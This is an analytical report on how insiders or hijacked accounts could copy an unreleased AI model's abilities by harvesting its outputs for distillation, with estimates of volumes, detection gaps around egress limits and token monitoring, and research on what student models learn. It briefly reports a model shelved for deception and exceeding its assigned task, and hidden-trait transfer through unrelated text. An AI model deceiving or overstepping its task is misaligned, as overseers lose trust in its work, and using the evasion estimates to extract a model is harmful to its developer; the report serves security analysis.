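# Capability extraction by insiders with unmetered query access to unreleased AI models

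## Who can query an unreleased model, and what they can see

Capability extraction means copying an AI model's abilities by training another model on the text it produces. The large extraction campaigns that AI developers have reported came from outsiders using the same paid services as ordinary customers. But many of the developers' own employees can query unreleased models with few limits on volume, and some can read parts of the output that customers never receive. An employee who misused that access, or an outsider who took over the employee's account, could try to copy a model's abilities without accessing the file that stores the model.

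### Weights, tokens and outputs

A large language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and remove its safeguards, so writing on security at AI companies tends to focus on theft of the weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main harms from a company's internal models into sabotage of its research, catastrophic misuse and exfiltration of weights. These categories do not include copying a model's abilities through its outputs, which also puts those abilities beyond the developer's control.

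Models read and write text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce the next token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Programs usually store these probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities. A token with a one-in-two chance has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a token with a one-in-a-hundred chance has one of about −4.6. Someone who reads only the finished answer sees the tokens the software picked and nothing about the alternatives.

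People query a model through a chat window or a programming interface, which lets software send requests and receive responses. Either way, the model's weights stay on the developer's machines. Developers measure copying campaigns by the number of exchanges, each made up of one request and its response.

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can be many times as long as the answer. Several large developers give customers a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, instead of the trace itself.

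Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's responses token by token. Distilling another developer's model without permission is called adversarial distillation.

### Between the end of training and release

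Before releasing a finished model, the developer tests it, adjusts it and usually puts it to work inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Delaney and colleagues also count public models that staff use with extra capabilities or weaker safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task and includes any model that does sensitive work such as generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The narrower category of unreleased models, which a developer uses or tests internally but does not offer to the public, matters most for extraction.

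Models stay in that category for varying lengths of time, and outsiders know the dates for only a few. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023. For GPT-5, released in 2025, Delaney and colleagues give three weeks of safety testing, but according to a footnote this covers only the time that METR, an independent evaluator, had with the model. OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. The recent case with the clearest dates is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025 with later revisions, adds three probable cases of internal use before release: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6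 and Opus 4.7. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has shortened since GPT-4. That may be right, but there is little evidence for it, because the GPT-5 figure is only a minimum.

Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, alongside the company's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The same disclosure included a "Model 1" that was not due for wide use even inside the company, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

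GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI had meant to sell it. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was due to launch in October and was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released that September. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task. A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release.

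More models may stay internal in future. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant said the risk of distillation might lead a company to hold back its largest model and sell only cheaper ones it had distilled from it. The sample is small, but the incentive to withhold models is clear. Delaney and colleagues point out that a wider gap between internal and public models makes the internal ones more attractive to steal.

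"Internal" access can also extend beyond a developer's own staff. Meta's definition covers only models that its own personnel can use, but an earlier paper quoted in the same legal analysis allows for a few external experts. In practice, evaluators such as METR, contractors who rate answers, and selected customers can also have access. In March 2026, while Mythos was still in testing, Fortune (2026) reported from a leaked draft that Anthropic planned to give outside organisations early access. Software agents count too, since they send queries under an employee's account, often with nobody watching each query. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose, among other things, the approximate number and seniority of the people with access.

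### Customer access and internal access compared

Few developers publish their rules for internal access, so the comparison below marks which parts of the internal column are supported by published accounts and which are inferred from how such systems work.

| Item | Customer | Internal access | Basis for the internal column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Charge per token | Usually no charge to the individual | Inferred |
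| Rate limits | Caps that depend on the customer's tier | Looser, or none for some work | Inferred |
| Misuse filters | On by default | Off in some settings | Documented |
| Raw reasoning traces | Often only a summary | Open to at least some research and safety staff | Inferred |
| Log-probabilities | None, or those of a few likely tokens | Available in principle for every token | Inferred |
| Variants without refusal training | Not on general offer | In use for research and testing | Documented |
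| Unfinished checkpoints | Not on general offer | Exist during training; who can query them is mostly unknown | Partly documented |

Price is the least important item. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists October 2026 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for both that Chinese model and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much, so a billion output tokens, or about 750 million words, would cost a customer $20,000. A serious competitor could easily afford that, so free access helps an individual acting alone more than it helps a company or a state.

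Paid access comes with limits and records that hinder extraction. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes external access as tiered, metered, logged and confined to defined interfaces. Internal access can go deeper. In some cases staff may rewrite the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. Some restrictions on a model's output are set in that configuration rather than in the weights, so permission to change it may let staff obtain more from the model. Internal use can still be monitored, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company does this. How much text a single account can generate under such monitoring is a separate question.

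Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that screen exchanges and block help with biological weapons. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters had nothing to do with distillation, and the episode is not evidence that anyone copied anything, but it shows that a safeguard on the customer product can be missing from another route to the same developer's models for that long. In other cases, the developer leaves safeguards off on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions models running without cyber safeguards for evaluation,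 some of them in a third party's test environment and one at the UK AI Security Institute.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so that testers can measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would hide. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, which reports that helpful-only snapshots existed alongside the standard model during training and that one was used in a trial on virology protocols. Someone training a copy could use such a version to get answers in areas where the customer version only refuses. An ordinary checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, will usually be weaker than the finished model, and would interest a competitor mainly for what it reveals about the training process.

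The evidence that insiders can see raw traces and log-probabilities is indirect. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how well their internal models do on tests of whether the chain of thought can be monitored. These tests require the trace, so some staff, or at least some of their software, must read it. Access to log-probabilities is even easier to infer, because the model computes them at every step whether or not the interface returns them. Developers have mostly not said whether engineers outside the research teams can see either. What customers can see varies. When Willison queried Kimi K3.1 Pro through its maker's interface, he received the reasoning trace along with the answer.

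The internal column is therefore best read as what some employees can do. A typical employee may have much less access, perhaps only a company chat tool with the same filters and summaries that customers get. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked significant information about how companies deploy models internally, and disclosures in 2026 have provided only some of it.

### Four actors behind one account

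An insider here is a person with authorised access who misuses it. A login name does not show why its owner is collecting outputs, or whether someone else is using the account. Delaney and colleagues assess insiders by means, motive and opportunity, and the people who might extract a model's abilities differ considerably on all three. The discussion below relies mostly on reasoning from their positions, because there are few public cases.

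A dishonest employee has the best opportunity, because they know which internal models are strongest and what normal use looks like, and they can wait. Ordinary work also makes extraction harder to notice. Staff at Anthropic use Mythos 5 and Model 2 to produce large quantities of output, in many cases to train other models. Someone collecting output for an unauthorised student model would generate much the same traffic but send the text somewhere else.

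A coerced employee has the same access and knowledge as a willing thief but serves someone else's purpose. Delaney and colleagues name foreign governments and criminal organisations as possible partners of an insider, and either could use threats as well as money. Vetting at hiring looks for signs of disloyalty or debt, so it will often miss a person who had neither when hired. Unlike a willing thief, someone acting under pressure may want a way out.

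If Anthropic's 50,000 contractors are typical, contractors are the largest group. They are probably also the group the developer knows least about, because outside vendors handled the vetting. Their access is usually narrower. Someone who rates answers on a feedback platform sees what the platform displays and may have no programming interface. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 per person over the eleven months, far too few for one contractor to assemble a large training set. A vendor, or a group of contractors working together, could gather much more. Some of the 133 million exchanges may also have been with models already on sale.

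The last of the four is an outsider with a compromised account. This person has the real user's permissions but not their knowledge, and has to work quickly, before the user or the security team notices. Delaney and colleagues leave such outsiders aside unless they collude with an insider, reasoning that the weights of a model in internal use are probably no easier to steal than those of a public one. That argument is sound for weights but not for outputs. Anyone can buy a public model's answers, so a stolen account for it adds little, whereas a stolen internal account may be the only way to get answers from an unreleased model.

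### The value of lead time

An unreleased model's outputs are most valuable while competitors have no equally good model to learn from. Once the model is on sale, a competitor can collect its answers as a customer, and the insider's only remaining advantage is access to what customers cannot get, such as raw traces. The answers lose most of their value once the competitor has built an equally good model.

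The lag between the leading closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) placed both kinds on a common scale of test scores and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had reached the same score as an open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

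The three-month figure changes over time. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Several earlier flagships were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and estimates that the average difference in ability is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On another index, which Willison quotes, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly above Fable 5.1 in October and trailed only Opus 5.5.

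All these measures count from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an insider's lead should be counted from that earlier date. If a model spends six weeks in internal use, as Mythos Preview did before its announcement, and open-weight models match it three months after its release, outputs taken on the first day of internal use would be about four and a half months ahead of anything a competitor could download. With GPT-4's six months of internal use, the lead would be nine months. Both figures assume that the model was as good on its first day of internal use as at release, which may not be true of the early version of Mythos Preview.

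Training the student also uses up part of that lead. If collection and training took two months, a lead of four and a half months would shrink to two and a half. The best open-weight model is only a stand-in for the relevant rival. Another leading developer with strong unreleased models might gain little from the outputs, but a laboratory half a year behind could gain a good deal if it had the computing power to use them.

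Models like Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra have no release date after which anyone can buy the same answers. Those answers keep their exclusive value until someone else trains an equally capable model or the developer sells a better one. That may not take long for Model 2, which Anthropic described as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

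## How much text one internal account can produce and remove

The threat from an insider also depends on how much output one person can collect. Some AI developers count the tokens each employee uses, and several of those counts became public in 2026.

### What the staff figures count

The highest figure is from OpenAI, where one engineer processed 210 billion tokens in a week of March 2026, more than any other employee, according to *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use*, a New York Times column reprinted in The Star. In the same column, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, estimated that one software agent running around the clock processes about 700 million tokens a week. The engineer's total is about 300 times that amount.

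In June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company's top user used about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone outside the company used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. That is about a ninth of the March rate, but the March week may have been exceptional, or the two counts may include different things. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which is between the two OpenAI figures.

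The Star also mentions a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who ran up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month. The user may have been a customer, since the same column describes staff at AI laboratories as having unlimited use of their companies' tools.

Most of the tokens in such totals are text the model read rather than wrote. A coding agent works in steps. At each step, its software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including opened files and the results of earlier commands, and the model adds a short command or comment. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) measured this in about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. At a typical step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Across all sessions, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, including reasoning,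 so output made up 0.34% of the total.

Data from two other coding products also put output's share of tokens below 1%. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of one week's GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026, covering 3.2 million users. The sample contained 44.9 trillion input tokens and 39.3 billion output tokens, an output share of 0.09%. The output count excludes reasoning, which made up about 41% of Codex's output in the TraceLab data. If reasoning made up the same proportion of Copilot's output, Copilot's share would be about 0.15%.

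Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that output makes up 0.6% of all tokens in the code editor Cursor. That total includes cached tokens, which are earlier context that the system has stored and can reuse with little computation. Without them, output is about 10% of the total. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff totals include cached tokens, and this matters more than any difference between the coding products.

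Caching also makes large token totals cheaper than they look. Munis calculates that Meta's top user could have cost the company more than $1.4 million, but this assumes that every token was billed at $5 per million. The usage that Zhu and colleagues recorded would have cost about $40,400 at list prices, or 73 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the Meta user's month would have cost about $206,000. If the Claude Code user with the $150,000 bill worked like the developers in the TraceLab data, the bill covered about 640 million output tokens. The same money spent only on output would have bought 6 billion, at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7.

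Heavy use has also become normal inside AI laboratories. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's October filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the monthly value of that use first exceeded Anthropic's monthly personnel expense, excluding stock compensation. *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) describes employers elsewhere cutting back because costs rose without a matching gain in productivity. A volume of use that would prompt questions at another company may therefore attract little attention at an AI developer.

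### A worked example: 800,000 training samples

DeepSeek used 800,000 training samples to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. An insider who wanted the same number of samples, at 5,000 tokens each, would need 4 billion output tokens. The table below applies each output share to OpenAI's record week and shows how long an account would take to produce that many tokens at the resulting rate.

| Basis for the output share | Output share | Output tokens in a 210-billion-token week | Time to reach 4 billion |
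|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, without reasoning | 0.09% | 0.18 billion | 22 weeks |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.34% | 0.71 billion | 5.6 weeks |
| Cursor, with cached tokens | 0.6% | 1.3 billion | 3.2 weeks |
| Round assumption | 1% | 2.1 billion | 1.9 weeks |
| Cursor, without cached tokens | 10% | 21 billion | 1.3 days |

The last row applies only if OpenAI leaves cached tokens out of its count. In the other rows, even the heaviest reported user would need two weeks to five months to write 4 billion tokens through ordinary coding. At Altman's figure of 100 billion tokens a month and a 1% share, it would take four months.

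Someone collecting training samples would use the model differently, with short questions and long answers. If each question took 500 tokens, the whole job would total 4.4 billion tokens, 91% of them output. That is about 2% of the record week and within the 1 to 10 billion tokens Erdil estimates he uses in a week. Ranking accounts by total tokens would therefore not single out this one.

Counting output tokens separately would be more informative. The 43 developers in the TraceLab data averaged about 4.3 million output tokens each over the study's roughly eight months, and the example requires more than 900 times that. Even the record week, if 1% of its tokens were output, produced only about half as much output as the example requires.

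The cost at public prices is modest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model, so the set would cost $160,000, and the questions would add about $3,200. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives the same price for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol would produce the set for $40,000. An unreleased model has no public price, so these figures indicate only the scale. Munis reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. The example would cost about $87,000 less than that amount.

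The resulting file is small compared with the weights of a large model. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters long, and a character of plain English text takes one byte, so 4 billion tokens take up about 16 GB. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1 TB, more than 60 times as much. The trillion is a round assumption, because developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish the sizes of those models.

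### Why egress limits protect weights better than text

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a secured network in a given time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes limits on data leaving the computing environments that hold the model weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, and did not disclose the permitted rate. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's systems.

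The method works because weights are large. Suppose a developer sets the limit at 10 GB a day. A thief would need 100 days to move 1 TB of weights, which gives the security team time to notice. Moving the 16 GB of text would take 38 hours. Whatever the limit, moving the text takes only 1.6% as long as moving the weights. To make the text take 100 days, the developer would have to cut the limit to 160 MB a day, and the weights would then take 17 years.

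A developer would find it hard to run a service under a limit that low, because a model's answers have to leave the secured environment to reach users. The sampled Copilot traffic contained 39.3 billion output tokens, or about 157 GB of text at four bytes a token. That is 22 GB a day from a sample of one product's users, although it was spread across more than 27 models. A developer could set a separate, much lower limit for internal traffic, but staff also need large quantities of answers.

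An insider who queries a model through a company tool may never have to bypass the egress limit around the weights, because the system normally delivers the text to the employee's laptop or a shared drive. The theft begins when the employee passes that text to someone outside, after the text has already left the environment that the limit protects.

Two-party control, Anthropic's other main protection for weights, has the same gap. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This is practical for a rare and sensitive operation but would not be for queries, since a single Copilot session averages about 41 model calls, most of them started by the agent itself.

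The standard that Anthropic set out to meet concerns theft of weights, so none of this is a flaw in it. The company addresses its other intellectual property in a broader security programme. The standard covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have no access to systems that process the weights and cannot request it temporarily. An employee who can only query a model may well belong to this group, but the standard protects the weights from that person, not the model's answers. The standard excludes insiders who have access to those systems or work for a state. The document dates from May 2025, and the company may have tightened its controls since then.

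Egress limits still help somewhat against text theft. Anthropic found that introducing them forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its general ability to detect and respond to problems. A team that knows its normal traffic is more likely to notice an unusual 16 GB transfer, even if the limit would allow it.

### What still constrains an insider

Generation speed still limits how much text an account without a quota can produce. Zhu and colleagues measured median speeds of roughly 34 to 61 tokens a second, depending on the product and on whether the measure includes waiting time. At those speeds, a single stream would need between two and four years to produce 4 billion tokens, while a thousand parallel streams would need about a day.

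Running a thousand streams at once is no longer unusual. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that a lead agent assigns to parts of a task. The supply of machines is probably a tighter limit. Axios notes that shortages of computing power can keep AI companies from meeting their customers' demand. A newly trained model that only staff use may run on a small share of the company's hardware, in which case a thousand extra streams would slow down colleagues' work and lead someone to ask who was responsible. A more patient insider could use fewer streams but would lose some of the lead time that makes the outputs valuable.

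Getting enough questions is a bigger obstacle than query speed. A set of 800,000 samples needs varied questions, because near-duplicates add little to the student model's training. A person writing one question a minute for eight hours every weekday would take more than six years. The insider therefore has to generate the questions with a model or find an existing collection. A few employees have an advantage because they work every day with the large question sets that developers keep for training and testing their own models.

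Saved records of ordinary work are a weaker substitute. The median output of 214 tokens per step is less than a twentieth of the length assumed in the example, and many outputs are tool commands that mean little without the surrounding files. The reasoning text in Claude Code and Codex session logs is also encrypted, so the developers could not read part of the output that their tools counted. Internal tools may store this text differently. Complete sessions would be more useful than single steps for training a coding agent, but they would also contain the developer's own code, which would make the theft more serious and easier to recognise.

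The insider must then get the files out of the company. This step is much like stealing any other confidential document, so ordinary corporate security applies. Anthropic's list of measures includes managed laptops, software that monitors them for suspicious activity, central logging and automated alerts. The small size of the file helps the insider, but the transfer can still leave a record, which investigators can compare with the logs of the account's queries. Usage monitoring can trigger an alert earlier, while the insider is still collecting the text.

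Stolen outputs are of little use to someone who cannot train a model on them. Unlike stolen weights, they require a capable base model, enough computing power to train it and people who know how to do so, and the resulting model may still fall short of the original. The likely buyers are therefore other AI developers, well-funded start-ups and states. A dishonest employee would have to approach one of them and risk being reported, or take the files to a new job. An outsider who has compromised an account on behalf of such an organisation already has a buyer, as does anyone who is coercing an employee.

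## What a copy learns from answers alone

The value of a file of 800,000 responses depends on how much a student model can learn from it. Research since 2023 suggests that students quickly learn to imitate a teacher's style and can learn a narrow skill from a modest number of examples. Broad ability is much harder to transfer this way, especially to a student that is already capable.

### From prompts to a trained student

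*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation from text in four steps. The copier assembles prompts, collects the teacher's responses, filters out the poor ones and fine-tunes a student on the remaining prompt-response pairs. Filtering is easiest in mathematics and programming, where the copier can compare a response with a known solution or run the code. Filtering and fine-tuning happen on the copier's own machines, where the teacher's developer cannot see them.

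Such a project can be very small. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical data sets to Meditron-7B, a medical model. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on a random 25,000 of the responses, using one graphics processor, for about $12 in all. AI developers work on a larger scale. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert puts their fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts, close to the 800,000 in the worked example above.

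During fine-tuning, the student reads a prompt and the teacher's response. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that the teacher wrote next, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. The program's measure of error, called the loss, is the negative sum of the student's log-probabilities for the teacher's tokens:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

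Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's response, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 times 8?" and the teacher's response is "It is 56", treated as three tokens for simplicity. The table gives invented probabilities for a student before and after a little training.

| Teacher's token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
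|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 56 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Total | | 2.30 | | 1.66 |

The loss has fallen by more than a quarter, yet the student is no better at multiplication. It has only learned how the teacher begins a sentence. Further training would probably make "56" more likely too, but the student might memorise this one product without learning to multiply. The formula weights every token equally, and most tokens in a typical answer are easier to predict than the one containing the result.

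This method requires only the teacher's text. A copier who can also see the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens can train the student to match them. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) draws this distinction between access from outside and access from inside.

### Four kinds of text a teacher can supply

Finished answers are the most familiar training material. A student trained on them learns the form, tone and content of responses in the areas the prompts cover.

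When the teacher works as an agent, the transcript records each command it gave to a tool and what the tool returned. A student trained on these transcripts learns which tool to use, how to react to an error message and when to stop. The student learns to predict only the teacher's part, with the tool's output as context.

The teacher can also grade or rank the work of other models. In reinforcement learning, the student makes attempts and the grades serve as rewards. The copier can request grades from the teacher during training, or collect them beforehand and train a separate reward model to predict the teacher's grades. Lambert doubts that live grading helps much, because grades from models are noisy and the strongest models cost too much to call that often. Unmetered access would remove the cost, but the insider would have to keep feeding an outside model's attempts into the company's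 systems throughout training, which is riskier than copying a file once.

Finally, the teacher can write new training tasks, ideally each with a test that checks the solution. The student then learns from these tasks through reinforcement learning without needing the teacher's answers, so the teacher's skill at the tasks does not limit how good the student can become. Good tasks are scarce. Lambert says getting prompts is now often the hardest part of building a data set, especially prompts that come with a working environment for later reinforcement learning.

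Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which outsiders collected answers, agentic coding and tool use, grades against a scoring guide, and requests that could yield tens of thousands of tasks. Published experiments deal mostly with finished answers, so much less is known about how much the other three help a student model.

### Style without ability in 2023

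Early in 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, most of it from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

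On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitation models scored no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. More data did not help. They had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The crowd workers, who were not specialists, often missed factual errors in confident, well-organised answers.

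Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the test from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad conversations instead lowered the score to 15.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage of training on very large amounts of text, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use what it already knows. The experiment is dated in some respects, because its student models were weak by today's standards, ChatGPT did not write out long reasoning, and 150 million tokens is less than 4% of the 4 billion in the example above.

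### Narrow skills and stronger students

Later results for narrow skills are consistent with this. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports on small models that learned from Qwen3-14B's summaries to include the main arguments of a court opinion. Most of the improvement came from 10 training documents, and using 100 or 1,000 brought smaller and less consistent gains. A student that learns from 10 examples must already have had nearly all of the skill and needed the examples only to learn what a good summary should contain.

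When a student model lacks a skill, its gains from training depend heavily on whether the answers include the working. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the outputs of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Before training, it solved 0.76% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised that to 3.43%, and training on examples that included the working raised it to between 52% and 55%. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model was not initially formatting its solutions in a way the test could credit, so part of the large gain may come from learning the format.

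A serious buyer would start from a much better student. For this reason, Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been thoroughly trained to follow instructions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. Jiang fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests). The study mainly tested defences, but its undefended run shows what ordinary copying achieved.

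| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 68.4% | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 94.5% | 91.5% | 98.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.04 | 8.20 | 8.44 |

The student gained almost nothing. It solved three fewer mathematics problems out of 500 and five fewer programming problems out of 164, so both drops may be chance. It improved only in conversation, where the untrained student model judged the quality of the responses and may have favoured answers like its own. In a further run, Jiang cut the teacher's responses down to only the final answers, and the student's mathematics score fell to 31.4%, apparently because it had learned to skip steps that it needed.

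This result comes from a single pair of models in one family, with a teacher only moderately better than its student and a small training set. A much stronger teacher could help the student more. Still, the result shows that a higher-scoring teacher does not guarantee that the student will improve.

Observers disagree about how much distillation contributes to leading models, but several think it falls well short of copying a whole model. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that developers can use distillation only as part of a larger training process and cannot "steal" a model wholesale with it. She described generating training data as one of its most common uses. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls data from leading models an efficient starting point for reasoning, but considers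 the overall effect oversold. Lambert thinks distillation's share of final performance is shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a model enters a field where its developer is far behind, such as research-level physics. If he is right, an unreleased model's answers would be most useful in the areas it has newly mastered.

### What limits the student

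The student model's own capacity is one limit on what it can learn from a teacher's answers. In the 2023 experiments, moving to a larger starting model improved test scores steadily, while adding more of ChatGPT's answers did not. The choice of teacher also matters. Lambert reports that a smaller, unexpected model often works best, and that the leading open projects have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers. A buyer of outputs from an unreleased model might therefore find them harder to use than those of an older model already on sale.

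Unmetered access does little to solve the separate problem of coverage. Libon and colleagues distinguish a copier's query budget, the number of requests it can make, from its data budget, the number of distinct prompts it has. Repeating a prompt lets the copier choose among several responses, but the student still learns nothing about subjects missing from the prompts. The fall from 20 to 15 on factual questions shows that even a large, varied set of conversations can make a student worse in an area the set covers thinly.

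Small weaknesses also add up over long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a teacher that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish about 90% of such tasks, while a student at 99% would finish about 37%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but this helps the teacher more than the student, because the teacher's transcripts mostly show situations that follow from its own good decisions. The student therefore has few examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher would not have made.

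Examples only partly convey skills that come from practice. A model trained by reinforcement learning has learned from many attempts, including its failures, while a collected answer shows only one finished attempt. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares training methods on long tasks in five areas. A student model could consult a stronger model during training but saw only its text. When the student learned by imitating the responses it received, it later completed 55.4% of tasks without help. When training instead scored the student's own attempts using that advice, it completed 59.8%. A third version, which learned from its own successes without an adviser, completed 52.1%. The differences are modest, so imitation seems to convey such skills at least partly.

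An insider could get round part of this limit by taking tasks and tests instead of answers, because the buyer could then use them to train its own model with reinforcement learning. The buyer would have to pay for that training, which takes far more computing power than fine-tuning on a file of text.

### Hidden traits in unrelated text

A student may also learn things that no reader could find in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the animal and trained a student on what was left. The student came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning, and in their experiments it worked only when teacher and student started from the same weights.

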